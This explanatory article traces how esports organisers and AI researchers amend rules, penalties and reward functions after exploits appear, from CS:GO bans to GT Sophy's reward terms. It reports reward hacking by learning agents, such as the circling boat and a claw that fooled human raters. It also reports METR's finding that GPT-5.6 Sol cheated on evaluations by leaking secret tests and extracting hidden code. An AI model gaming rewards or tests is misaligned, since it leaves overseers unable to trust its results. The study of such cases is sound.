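# Amending game rules and objective functions after exploits are discovered, for human players and learning agents

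## What an exploit is and what a designer can change

An exploit is a way to win or score that a game's rules or code allow in practice but its designers did not intend. After players discover one, game designers and tournament organisers often make an amendment, which is a change to the rulebook, the code or the scoring. Researchers who train computer programs to play games also have to make changes. They give the program a quantity to maximise, called its objective function, and the program often finds a way to raise that quantity that has little to do with playing well.

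### The layers of a competitive game

Esports are organised competitions in video games, and a match has three layers. In the shooter Counter-Strike 2, for example, one team tries to plant a bomb and the other tries to prevent that or defuse the bomb in time. The code determines what is possible, such as where a player can stand, how far a bullet travels and where the bomb can go. The scoring turns events into a result. The planting team wins the round if the bomb explodes, and a league may then convert match wins into points in a table. The tournament rulebook is the top layer, which the organiser writes and officials enforce.

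The layers can conflict. Lan ETS, a gaming event that held a Counter-Strike 2 tournament in 2025, forbids players to plant the bomb where the other team cannot defuse it. The game's code allows such a plant, and the scoring awards the round for it. The only safeguards are the rulebook and an official, who may award rounds to the opponents or order a rematch.

The layers also have different owners. Valve publishes Counter-Strike 2 and controls its code, while ESL, which runs a professional circuit for the game, controls only its own rules and has to work around the game as it is. When Counter-Strike 2 came out, ESL promised in *A REMINDER ON BUGS AND RULES* (2023) to publish a list of legal and illegal "pixel boosts" (positions that players reach by standing on slivers of the map's geometry), and expected to revise the list as the game changed. In 2025 ESL updated its rule on in-game items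 to address further ways of exploiting them. ESL also revises its rulebook on its own schedule, and ESL (2026) changed it for the second season of the year, partly in response to feedback from the first.

Organisers also rely on players' understanding of the game, which no code contains. NSE, which runs student tournaments, expects its players to follow the "letter and spirit" of the rules. Students can do that because they know roughly what the game is for.

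### The parts of a learning agent's task

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for games, the agent tries actions, receives scores in return, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher scores. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a standard reinforcement learning set-up in which agents were trained to play hide-and-seek.

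The environment is the game or simulator in which the agent acts. In the hide-and-seek game, it was a simulated space with rooms, walls, two ramps and between three and nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. A reward is the number that an agent receives at each step. Hiders got +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Each game, or episode, lasted 240 steps, and the first 40 percent were a preparation period with no reward.

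An agent that cared only about the next reward would plan badly, so researchers train it to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. They usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ were 0.9, a reward of 10 arriving twenty steps from now would count for only about 1.2. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

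A learning agent's environment corresponds to a video game's code and its reward to the scoring, but nothing corresponds to the rulebook. No official watches the episode, so Baker and colleagues must write anything they want to forbid into the reward or the simulator. For example, they gave a reward of −10 to any agent that strayed too far from the play area. The agent also isn't given the reasons for its rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, observes that human players may respect unwritten limits out of common sense, whereas an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented."

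### The program that paused Tetris

In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Murphy (2013) set out to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console with 2,048 bytes of general memory. He wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but added a disclaimer that the work was real.

Murphy's software inferred an objective from recordings of his play, without being given a definition of winning. He played each game briefly while recording the console's memory. A first program then searched for bytes that tended to rise, assuming that progress always increases some number, such as the score, the level, or Mario's position on the screen. One byte can fall while a more important one rises, as when Mario passes from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1. The program therefore uses lexicographic orderings, which read several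 bytes together like the digits of an odometer, with the leftmost counting most. It builds many of these orderings from different slices of the recording. Each gets a weight equal to its final value minus its initial value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ordering that ends lower than it began gets zero weight.

A second program plays the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore the exact state of play. This lets the program try a sequence of button presses, check the outcome and go back. It keeps 40 possible continuations, mostly assembled from ten-frame snippets of Murphy's own play. It commits to the ten frames (a sixth of a second) that look likely to raise the objective most, then repeats the process. This is search more than learning, because the program doesn't train a policy over many games, but it pursues its objective as literally as a learning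 agent does.

In Tetris, the program completed no lines, and Murphy called its placement of pieces worse than random. It may have placed them badly because every piece earns a few points on landing. When the stack was so high that the next piece would end the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

Murphy had given the program no notion of losing, so its pause in Tetris was not a refusal to lose. It could press the start button because Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus, which put the button in the snippets. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising continuation. Murphy guessed that the paused game counted as modest progress because bytes such as the position in the music kept advancing. The same explanation probably fits Tetris. Murphy offers no separate one for that game, but he found what appeared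 to be frame counters in its objective, and these increase whatever the player does.

Murphy did not fix the "start button problem" but listed it under future work. He did not feel good about blacklisting the button, because in Bubble Bobble the program had come out of its long pause and quickly killed three monsters. He suggested letting the search skip a turn instead. The paper contains no amended run of Tetris. In the abstract of a talk on the project, Murphy said the approach works on dozens of games "without modification".

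Murphy did make repairs for Super Mario Bros., the game on which he tuned everything. The program kept jumping onto a ledge to collect four coins and then stayed in the dead end until time ran out. He spent about six weekends on this stretch and added a procedure for going back to revise recent moves, which did not help. While writing the paper, he found a mistake in the formula that weighted the orderings. After he corrected it, Mario took the coins, jumped back down and finished the level, then leapt into the first pit of the next one. Murphy believed that the pit really was the best option available, because dying set Mario back only one screen and the objective did not count lives.

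### The boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes the best-known case of a learning agent trained on a faulty score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for getting around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and used its score as the reward, assuming the score would reflect how well a player raced.

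The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. Most people who play CoastRunners are trying to finish, so this comparison is weak evidence of who is better at hitting targets. But according to Clark and Amodei, the agent scored more than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way, which made racing the inferior policy under that reward.

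A reader might expect the post to end with a corrected reward, for instance one that pays for distance along the track. Clark and Amodei report none. Apart from a remark about taking care over reward functions, they propose three ways of relying less on a hand-written reward:

- The agent could learn from demonstrations by imitating people, the vast majority of whom would try to complete the course.
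- People could judge the agent's episodes, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.
- The agent could train on many similar games and infer from them that in a race one is supposed to finish (transfer learning).

They also name weaknesses, mainly in the last of these. An agent that has learned from many racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences may apply that lesson in a setting where the consequences are serious. A neural network that extrapolates rewards may assign high values to situations that match no sensible goal.

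Human feedback soon proved exploitable too. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the clip that came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This was a patch, an amendment aimed at one discovered exploit, and they needed it even though the system was meant to spare them from writing a reward by hand.

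*Gym Retro* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of a platform with over 1,000 games, reports that agents in numerous games farmed points and ignored the mission, as the boat did. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, for example, the characters ran in endless loops.

Other researchers preserved the flaw as a test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, contains a miniature boat race on a grid, in which an agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and can keep collecting points by stepping on and off a single tile. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same grid, with episodes of at most 200 steps. The researchers wanted to start with well-behaved agents, so they trained them on a hidden score that measures real progress around the track. They note that an agent trained on the visible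 reward discovers the exploit by itself.

### Bugs, strong strategies and faulty scores

People use the word "exploit" loosely for several things that call for different responses.

A software bug is a fault in the code that makes the game do something its programmers did not intend. Murphy's program found one in Super Mario Bros. The game counts Mario as stomping on an enemy if he is moving downward when they touch, even if the enemy is above him. The program used this to bounce off the feet of a falling Goomba and reach a platform that was otherwise too high. Many bugs help nobody and only spoil a match, so Esports World Cup's *EWC 26 VALORANT Rulebook*, for a team shooter, treats bugs and exploits under separate headings, with rules for rolling back a round after a game-breaking bug.

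A strong strategy can look as strange as an exploit without being one. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line, where convention allowed it only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. Human players now regard the idea as reasonable, according to recollections by David Silver of DeepMind that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. Winning at Go is exactly what the objective of Go measures, so there was nothing to amend. A video game publisher may still weaken a legal strategy because it makes matches dull or crowds out the alternatives, but that is a judgment about what sort of game people should play.

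A score can be faulty even when the game works as built and the agent breaks no rule, as in CoastRunners, where the points measured something other than racing. Dharna and colleagues give another example from NetHack, a dungeon game whose aim is to fetch an amulet from the depths and return with it. Agents succeed so rarely that they can learn almost nothing from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly reward the game score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behavior in CoastRunners similarly, saying that rewards along the way can make learning easier but can also change which policy is best.

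These categories overlap more than the examples suggest. In Minecraft, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough can make the item appear without crafting it. The item is useless, but OpenAI's researchers had written a reward function that counted it as obtained, so their agent collected the reward this way without ever making the tools it needed next. The exploit combined a bug in the game with a fault in the score. The CoastRunners exploit also seems to have depended on the track as well as the score, since Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the agent would have circled forever if the track had no lagoon.

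The same collection includes a StarCraft II case whose classification depends on how the researchers fixed it. Agents that were supposed to learn to fight discovered that if they left the area where they controlled their units, the game's fairly competent built-in program took over and won the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a weakness of the environment. They write that the same behaviour would have counted as a fault in the reward if the researchers had instead subtracted reward for leaving the area.

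### Where an amendment can go

It helps to sort amendments by which of four places the designer changes. Designers can also combine changes. For example, when the hiders in an early version of hide-and-seek learned to run away forever across an endless plain, the researchers both walled in the play area and penalized agents for leaving it.

A prohibition leaves the behaviour possible but penalises it. Lan ETS forbids "pixel walking" along edges of the map. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) subtracts reward when a simulated car cuts corners, in proportion to the car's speed and the time it spends with at least three tyres outside the track.

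A designer can change how many points a behaviour earns. England's Football League raised the value of a win from two points to three in 1981 so that teams would be less willing to settle for draws. A researcher rewarded a Pokémon-playing agent for seeing new things, and the agent earned rewards by watching animated flowers and water, so the researcher raised the threshold for what counted as new.

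Changing the game itself removes the opportunity for an exploit. Valve can reshape a Counter-Strike 2 map so that a pixel boost no longer holds a player up, and the StarCraft researchers changed the boundary logic.

A designer can change which inputs a player may use or when play stops. The Esports World Cup's VALORANT rulebook, for example, has separate provisions for timeouts, technical pauses and emergency pauses. Researchers who train simulated humanoids to walk commonly end a trial once the torso drops below a set height. Without that rule, one agent fell over immediately and learned to glide along on its hips.

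## Tournament bans and penalty terms for named exploits

When tournament organisers ban an exploit, the game's code still permits it, so the ban depends on people. Someone must discover the exploit, the organisers must write a rule that covers it, and officials must notice when a player breaks the rule and decide what happens to the match and the player. A penalty term does a similar job for a learning agent by adding a negative reward whenever the researchers' code detects a specified behaviour.

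### The boost on Overpass

In November 2014, DreamHack Winter in Jönköping, Sweden, hosted the year's last major tournament in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO). The two favourites, Fnatic and LDLC, met in a quarter-final that went to a deciding third map, Overpass. A map normally lasts up to 30 rounds, and the teams swap sides after 15. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Counter-Strike And Controversy At Dreamhack*, LDLC took the first half 12–3 and won the next round, so it needed only three more rounds to win the match.

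Fnatic then revealed a boost, a position that players reach by standing on one another. One player stood on a stray pixel of the map, in what looked like empty air, and a teammate stood on his head. The upper player could see most of the map, including where LDLC started each round. Fnatic overturned the deficit and won.

Fnatic's coach, Devilwalk, admitted afterwards that the team had known about the spot for over two months. Valve asks professional teams for feedback on its maps so it can remove such faults, and Kotaku's *Pro Cheating Fiasco Leads To Incredible Counter-Strike Final Match* (2014) adds that teams are supposed to report what they find. But a team that reports an exploit loses the advantage, and Rock Paper Shotgun estimated that this one could have been worth $100,000 to Fnatic.

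It was unclear which rule Fnatic's boost broke. Rock Paper Shotgun could not find DreamHack's rules for 2014, so it consulted those for 2013, which prohibited both pixel walking and any exploit that makes textures transparent. The boost involved both. But according to GosuGamers (2014), the LDLC player Nathan "NBK" Schmitt wrote on Twitter during the dispute that DreamHack allowed pixel walking and that the offence was seeing through textures.

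According to *Un règlement pour les régir tous*, published on the Counter-Strike site VaKarM, the organisers removed the pixel-walking clause after discussions with Valve showed how hard it is to define pixel walking precisely. Players stand on small ledges and on each other all the time, and an official watching a match cannot easily tell an intended ledge from an accidental one. VaKarM remarked that someone might have to open Hammer, Valve's map editor, to check every boost. It also asked organisers to publish their rules online well in advance, so that nobody would argue from an old rulebook.

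Fnatic used the boost in front of a large live audience, so it was easy to detect. The administrators on duty ruled it acceptable during the match. LDLC appealed, and DreamHack decided the teams should replay the second half from 12–3. Fnatic then filed a complaint about a boost LDLC had used. NBK objected that this complaint came six hours late, and that LDLC's players had to leave the venue while Fnatic's could stay and talk to the officials.

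DreamHack ultimately ordered a replay of the whole map because both teams had used transparent textures and an "immortal bug", which apparently protected players from damage. After a night of furious reaction from the Counter-Strike community, Fnatic forfeited the match before the replay, and LDLC went on to win the tournament.

### The coaches who watched the other team

Six years later, officials faced a CS:GO exploit that almost nobody could see. A coach could join the game server to follow his own team, but a certain combination of steps triggered a bug that left his camera elsewhere on the map, perhaps where the opponents started. He could then tell his players what he saw.

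ESL and DreamHack had no rule about coaches' cameras, so they applied ESL's general rule on the use of bugs and glitches. They reviewed recent matches, consulted Valve and named three coaches who had knowingly misused the coach spectating bug. ESL's *Exploitation of coach spectating bug in CS:GO* (2020) lists how much each coach used the bug, the ban he received and the ban that replaced it later in September.

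| Coach and team | Tournament | Use of the bug | First ban | Revised ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechanoGun, Hard Legion | ESL One Road to Rio | 6 maps in 3 matches | 24 months | 36 months |
| HUNDEN, Heroic | DreamHack Masters Spring | 10 rounds on 1 map | 12 months | 8 months |
| dead, MIBR | ESL One Road to Rio | 1 round on 1 map | 6 months | 6.5 months |

The organisers also disqualified the three teams retroactively and took away their prize money and ranking points from the tournament. According to ESL, several other coaches had run into the bug without abusing it, so officials could not penalise a coach just for having a misplaced camera and had to judge what the coach did next.

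The Esports Integrity Commission (ESIC), whose members include ESL, DreamHack and other organisers, issued the revised bans. It hired Michal Slowinski, the referee who had discovered the abuse, and collected 99,650 demos, which are files that reproduce a match inside the game. ESIC's *Esports Integrity Commission Findings from investigation into CS:GO Spectator Bug Exploitation* describes how software searched the demos for signs of the bug and flagged suspects, which people then reviewed by hand to remove false positives.

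By 28 September 2020, ESIC had sanctioned 37 people, and ESL put the number of affected maps at 96. ESIC reported this as 0.1 percent of all the demos, but it had reviewed only about a fifth of them, so the rate among reviewed demos was closer to 0.5 percent. The unreviewed demos may well have contained less abuse, since ESIC thought it had probably already dealt with the most substantial cases.

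ESIC set the bans with a matrix so that coaches who had used the bug about as often and for about as long would get similar sentences. The tiers ran from five to 36 months, according to Upcomer (2020), and 19 coaches confessed. Inven Global reported that confessing before ESIC announced the investigation cut a ban by 40 percent, and that a later confession cut it by 25 percent if ESIC accepted it in full. ESIC shortened HUNDEN's ban mainly because he had helped the investigation. ESIC said new evidence had also contributed to the changes in the three original sentences.

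According to Dot Esports, Sergey "starix" Ischuk, a former coach of the team Na'Vi, had said that he learned of the bug four years earlier. ESIC found that he had used it in 15 rounds of a qualifying match for a 2017 tournament. ESIC also found evidence that people had told administrators at non-member tournaments about the bug as early as 2017, but it did not know what those administrators had done with the reports.

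Even with every demo available, detection took a lot of work. When investigators found a variant of the bug, they had to write a new detection script and run it over every demo again, as the Swedish broadcaster SVT reported in *New coach bug found in professional matches (now 3-4 in total)*. One variant was especially hard to tell from a false positive. AFK Gaming's *ESIC Announces Details Of Incoming Ban Wave Over Spectator Bug Abuse* later reported that the basic version of the bug affected 1,311 rounds in 98 matches and involved 47 participants in addition to the original 37.

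In *ESIC's novel sanctioning methods in the CS:GO "coach spectator bug" case*, the lawyer Daniel Kozelko reports that ESIC eventually concluded that this form of cheating had been widespread and decided against further historical investigations. He also describes a simpler measure by Valve, which barred coaches from the server and the players' room during live play, so they no longer had an in-game camera to exploit.

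### Sirlin's tests for a ban

David Sirlin, a game designer, argues in his book *Playing to Win* that organisers should ban very little. He usually criticises the "scrub", a player who calls any tactic "cheap" if it beats him and wants it banned. In the chapter *What Should Be Banned?*, he says a ban must be enforceable, discrete and warranted.

A ban is enforceable only if officials can reliably detect or prevent what it prohibits. Sirlin imagines a fighting game in which a move is unfairly unblockable only if the player times it to within a sixtieth of a second. A referee couldn't tell whether the player hit that moment deliberately, hit it by luck or narrowly missed it.

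A ban is discrete only if it completely defines what it forbids. Sirlin's example is a ban on "camping", or waiting in one place for too long, in a shooting game. A server can measure exactly how long a player waits, so the ban is enforceable. But if the limit is three minutes and camping is the best tactic, players will camp for two minutes and 59 seconds. A tournament for the card game Magic: The Gathering can ban a card without this problem, because a deck either contains the card or doesn't.

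Most proposed bans fail the test of being warranted. Sirlin describes a bug in Super Puzzle Fighter II Turbo, a game in which players try to fill each other's basins with blocks. The bug turns a weak emergency move into a huge attack, and a player who doesn't use it can hardly beat one who does. But when everyone knows the trick, players can cancel out each other's attacks or store the incoming blocks as ammunition, so Sirlin thinks the bug changes the game but doesn't warrant a ban. He advises anyone who thinks a tactic breaks the game to win some tournaments with it.

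He does accept a few bans. He would let organisers immediately forbid glitches that crash the game, remove an opponent's units, or can be performed by only one side. The American ban on Akuma, a secret character in Super Street Fighter 2 Turbo, passes all his tests. A character is as easy to define and notice as a card, and most other characters cannot beat Akuma at all. Top players in Japan get a similar result through a tacit agreement not to use Akuma.

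A general ban on pixel walking fails Sirlin's second test for the reason VaKarM gives, but DreamHack could have banned the one spot on Overpass, which is discrete and which officials could easily have recognised. Sirlin's standard probably warranted that narrower ban, though the evidence is thin. VaKarM describes players in the boost as practically invulnerable, and a position that reveals the opponents' start and can't be attacked leaves them little to discover. However, each team plays half the map on the side that can reach the spot, and one comeback doesn't prove that nothing can be done about it.

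The coach bug clearly needs a ban because teams can't counter a coach they don't know is watching them. The offense is also fairly easy to define, except for whether the coach must have used what he saw. Enforcement was harder because nobody could detect the bug during a match, and officials could detect it afterwards only because the demos (match recordings) had survived.

Sirlin allows for imperfect enforcement in some cases. In the mailbag for *Playing to Win*, he discusses turbo buttons, which press themselves 60 times a second. Online tournaments can't detect all of them, but he reports that hardly anyone cheats this way, because a good player has too much reputation to lose. The coaches are a partial counterexample, since they also had reputations to lose and at least 37 of them took the risk. Abuse was rare in the demos, which may be because most coaches were honest or only because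 most had never heard of the bug.

### Named bans and catch-all clauses

An organiser can ban a particular exploit by name or forbid exploits in general. ESL's rule on bugs and glitches is general. ESIC's *Esports Integrity Commission statement on exploitation of a bug in CS:GO* also relied on general wording, finding the three coaches in breach of articles on cheating in ESIC's code of conduct. A general rule can cover an exploit before organisers know about it. They could not have banned the coach bug by name until it was discovered, and by then coaches had been using it for years.

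But a catch-all clause gives players less warning. Players may regard a familiar bug as an advanced technique, and they cannot know whether an official will object. Sirlin complains about online game developers who permanently ban people for playing in ways that the rules allow but the developers did not intend. In another chapter, *How Far Should You Go to Win?*, he argues that any move a tournament allows is part of the game. On this view, if DreamHack's rules permitted the boost, Fnatic was right to use it and the organisers were at fault. An organiser with a clause about the spirit of the game would conclude the opposite.

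Sirlin wants the rules for what players do inside the game to be exact, with no judgment calls. He thinks vague rules are unavoidable for behavior outside the game, such as shouting during a match, because someone will always find an insult that isn't on the list. The coach bug falls between the two, because the coach moved a camera inside the game and then spoke to his players outside it.

VaKarM also wanted the rules on in-game play to leave more room for judgment. It recommended a rule from another tournament, EMS Cologne, which allowed players to stand on teammates unless this let them look over a wall or ceiling "that should not be allowed according to map design." VaKarM acknowledged that officials might disagree about such a rule, but a list of known bugs can't cover maps that don't exist yet. It also pointed out that the narrower clause on transparent textures had targeted the wrong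 thing, since it applied to LDLC's boost as well as Fnatic's. Such technical clauses risked over-restriction (blocking legitimate play along with the exploit) because a strict official could have used them against many positions that players considered normal.

ESL's planned list of pixel boosts instead names positions one at a time. Players then know what is allowed, but only until someone finds a new ledge. Officials can also use both approaches in sequence, acting under a general clause when an exploit first appears and banning it by name once they understand it well enough to describe it.

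### Penalty terms in Gran Turismo

Researchers at Sony AI had the same difficulties when they tried to teach a learning agent racing etiquette. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In races between people, some contact is acceptable, and human stewards review collisions and consider the circumstances. The game forces a penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. The agent received a signal that two cars had touched, but no signal of whether anyone deserved a penalty.

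GT Sophy earned reward mainly for progress along the track. The researchers subtracted reward for several kinds of driving:

- Leaving the course, with a penalty of the time off course multiplied by the square of the car's speed. The agent also got no progress reward while it was off course.
- Touching a wall, with a penalty of the contact time multiplied by the square of the speed.
- Any collision with another car, at a fixed penalty regardless of fault.
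- Running into the car in front, with an extra penalty that rose with the square of the difference in velocity.
- "Unsporting" collisions at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. These carried a further fixed penalty if the agent hit an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a curve without an opponent having run into it from behind.

They also adjusted the off-course penalty for Sarthe. Squaring the very high speeds there produced enormous numbers, so they multiplied by the speed instead of its square. They also doubled the penalty in two difficult chicanes (sharp double bends).

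Earlier work on the same game shows why the size of a penalty should depend on speed. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) first tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. The agent ignored the penalty when it was small, but when it was large, the agent avoided walls by braking fully and standing still. They then switched to a penalty based on the car's kinetic energy, which also grows with the square of the speed.

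Collisions with other cars were harder to penalize, because fault matters. Wurman and colleagues tried to write penalties that assigned blame, but as their model of blame became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The researchers instead penalized every collision. At Sarthe, increasing that penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision term. They also tested agents without some of the penalties. An agent without the off-course penalty stayed within bounds on 90 percent of its laps instead of 98 percent, and it was slower. Agents without some of the collision penalties drove notably more aggressively.

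On 2 July 2021, four GT Sophy cars raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers and lost 86–70 on points. They won the rematch on 21 October by 104–52. In between, the researchers made small changes to the rewards, but they also improved the training, enlarged the neural network and gave the agent a better mix of practice opponents, so the result doesn't show how much the new rewards contributed. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many variations of the reward and then used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

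Later agents use the same combination. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses both a fixed penalty for any contact with another car and a penalty that grows with the difference in speed.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to automate reward tuning, which they describe as still largely manual trial and error. A language model wrote candidate reward functions from a short description of the goal, and the researchers trained an agent on each of the most promising. A second model compared the agents' driving in pairs, partly from video, and chose the best agent. A person then commented on that agent's driving before the next round. They report agents competitive with GT Sophy, though they tested only one car on one track. The method in effect brings back a steward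 to judge the driving as a whole, while the language model writes the penalty terms.

### How large a penalty has to be

Tournament bans and penalty terms discourage an exploit under the same condition. Suppose the exploit brings a gain G, officials or code detect it with probability d, and the player loses P each time they do. The exploit remains worthwhile as long as

G > d × P

In an invented example, an exploit gains 10 points, the penalty is 30 points and the detection rate is 25 percent. The expected penalty is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, so the exploit still gains 2.5 points on average. It stops being worthwhile if the penalty rises above 40 points or the detection rate rises above one third.

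This version assumes that players keep the gain even if officials catch them. ESL took back prize money and points, so a player in that case keeps the gain only if undetected. The condition becomes (1 − d) × G > d × P. With the same invented numbers, a penalty of 30 is already enough to make the exploit break even, because both sides equal 7.5.

Larger penalties can also discourage legitimate play when innocent players are sometimes punished. Suppose the same detector wrongly punishes 2 percent of legitimate plays. A penalty of 30 then lowers the expected value of each legitimate play by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, and a penalty of 40 lowers it by 0.8. A legitimate move worth 0.7 would be worth making under the smaller penalty but not under the larger one. GT Sophy's timidity at Sarthe has a similar explanation. The game detected every collision, but the penalty applied whether or not the agent was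 to blame, so a larger penalty also reduced the expected reward for harmless close racing.

Poor detection makes false alarms more harmful because the organiser has to compensate with a larger penalty. To deter the exploit, P must exceed G/d. If f is the rate of false alarms, the expected penalty for a legitimate play is then at least f × G/d, which is 0.8 in the invented example. If detection fell to 5 percent, P would have to exceed 200, and this minimum would rise to 4. If detection improved to 50 percent, P would only have to exceed 20, and the minimum would fall to 0.4. Improving detection is therefore usually better than raising the penalty, provided it doesn't produce more false alarms.

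False alarms can also outnumber real cases when an exploit is rare. If 50 of 10,000 matches involved an exploit, roughly the rate in the CS:GO demos that ESIC had reviewed, the hypothetical detector would catch 12 or 13 of them and wrongly flag 199 others, so it mattered that ESIC checked the flagged demos by hand.

Punishing a whole team can penalize players who had no part in the exploit. ESL disqualified teams for their coaches' actions, although ESIC could not establish whether the teams had been complicit. ESIC later investigated Heroic's players, giving one a minor sanction and clearing four, according to Rawat's *ESIC Sanctions Niko for Complicity in HUNDEN Coaching Bug Abuse*.

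An organiser may also be unable to impose the penalty it has announced. ESIC received so many allegations of "ghosting" (getting information about opponents from outside the game, such as from a live broadcast) that punishing it consistently would have meant banning many players and coaches, and in a few cases entire teams.

Human players have to guess at d and P. Few coaches in 2017 could have expected someone to search years of old matches in 2020, so the bans probably had little influence on what they did at the time. A learning agent experiences the penalty repeatedly during training, so its policy reflects how often the penalty is applied. Discounting also makes the timing of the penalty matter. GT Sophy acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, so a penalty ten seconds after a collision would count for about a third of its value. Wurman and colleagues looked for penalties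 that applied at the moment of impact.

### Deciding what an exploited result is worth

An official who discovers an exploit after the match must decide whether the result counts. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, faced the same question in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the longest take a person about a day.

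METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the answer METR expected.

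METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

DreamHack's officials and Fnatic went through similar options in a single night. The officials first let the boosted rounds stand, then threw them out and ordered a replay. Fnatic then forfeited, which turned its win into a loss. A replay works better for a tournament than discarding attempts does for METR, because the teams would have produced a new result to replace the old one. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

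The other two treatments also have problems. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. All three estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the exact wording of its task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the way it wrote its rules may partly explain the high rate.

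## Ranking formulas and reward functions

Bans and penalty terms depend on officials or code detecting the exploit each time it happens. A designer can avoid the need for detection by changing how points are awarded. When England's Football League made wins more valuable, no referee had to judge whether a team was playing for a draw, because the new formula applied to every match. But the designer has to predict how players will respond, and a formula that looks sensible can reward behavior the designer didn't intend.

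### Placement points in Apex Legends

Apex Legends is a battle royale, a shooting game in which 20 squads of three players land on the same map and the last surviving squad wins. A shrinking ring damages anyone outside it, which pushes the squads together. In ranked play, players gain or lose points in each match, and their total determines their rank. The ranks run from Rookie through Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum and Diamond to Master and Apex Predator.

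Before May 2023, players lost between 0 and 175 points for entering each match, with larger deductions at higher ranks. According to the *Arsenal Ranked Update* (2023) from EA, the game's publisher, this put too much pressure on players to get eliminations and made the goals of ranked play differ from rank to rank. For season 17, EA set the deduction at 35 points for everyone and tied most of the reward to placement, the position in which a squad finishes. It reasoned that a successful player should do better than half of the field, so it guaranteed a gain for tenth place or better and a loss for anything lower. Eliminations still earned a bonus that depended on placement, but EA did not count repeated eliminations of the same opponent.

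EA's *Resurrection Patch Notes* set out the formula for season 18, which began in August 2023, beside the one it replaced.

| Placement | Season 17 | Season 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 85 |
| 4 | 125 | 70 |
| 5 | 100 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 40 |
| 7 | 60 | 25 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 |
| 9 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 11–13 | −25 | −30 (−45 in Diamond and above) |
| 14–20 | −35 | −50 (−75 in Diamond and above) |

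(The patch notes give 24 points for ninth place in season 17, while the May announcement gives 25.)

Under the season 17 formula, a squad could gain points without firing a shot if it hid until half of the other squads had eliminated one another. Players call this "ratting". EA's *July 2023 Ranked Dev Blog* reports that players spent more time idle, both crouching and standing, after the season began, mostly because they were hiding and avoiding others. EA also noticed teams staying outside the ring to delay meeting other teams. According to DBLTAP's *How Many People Are Masters in Apex Legends?*, the professional player Christopher "sweetdreams" Sexton reached Apex Predator, the top rank, without using any weapons.

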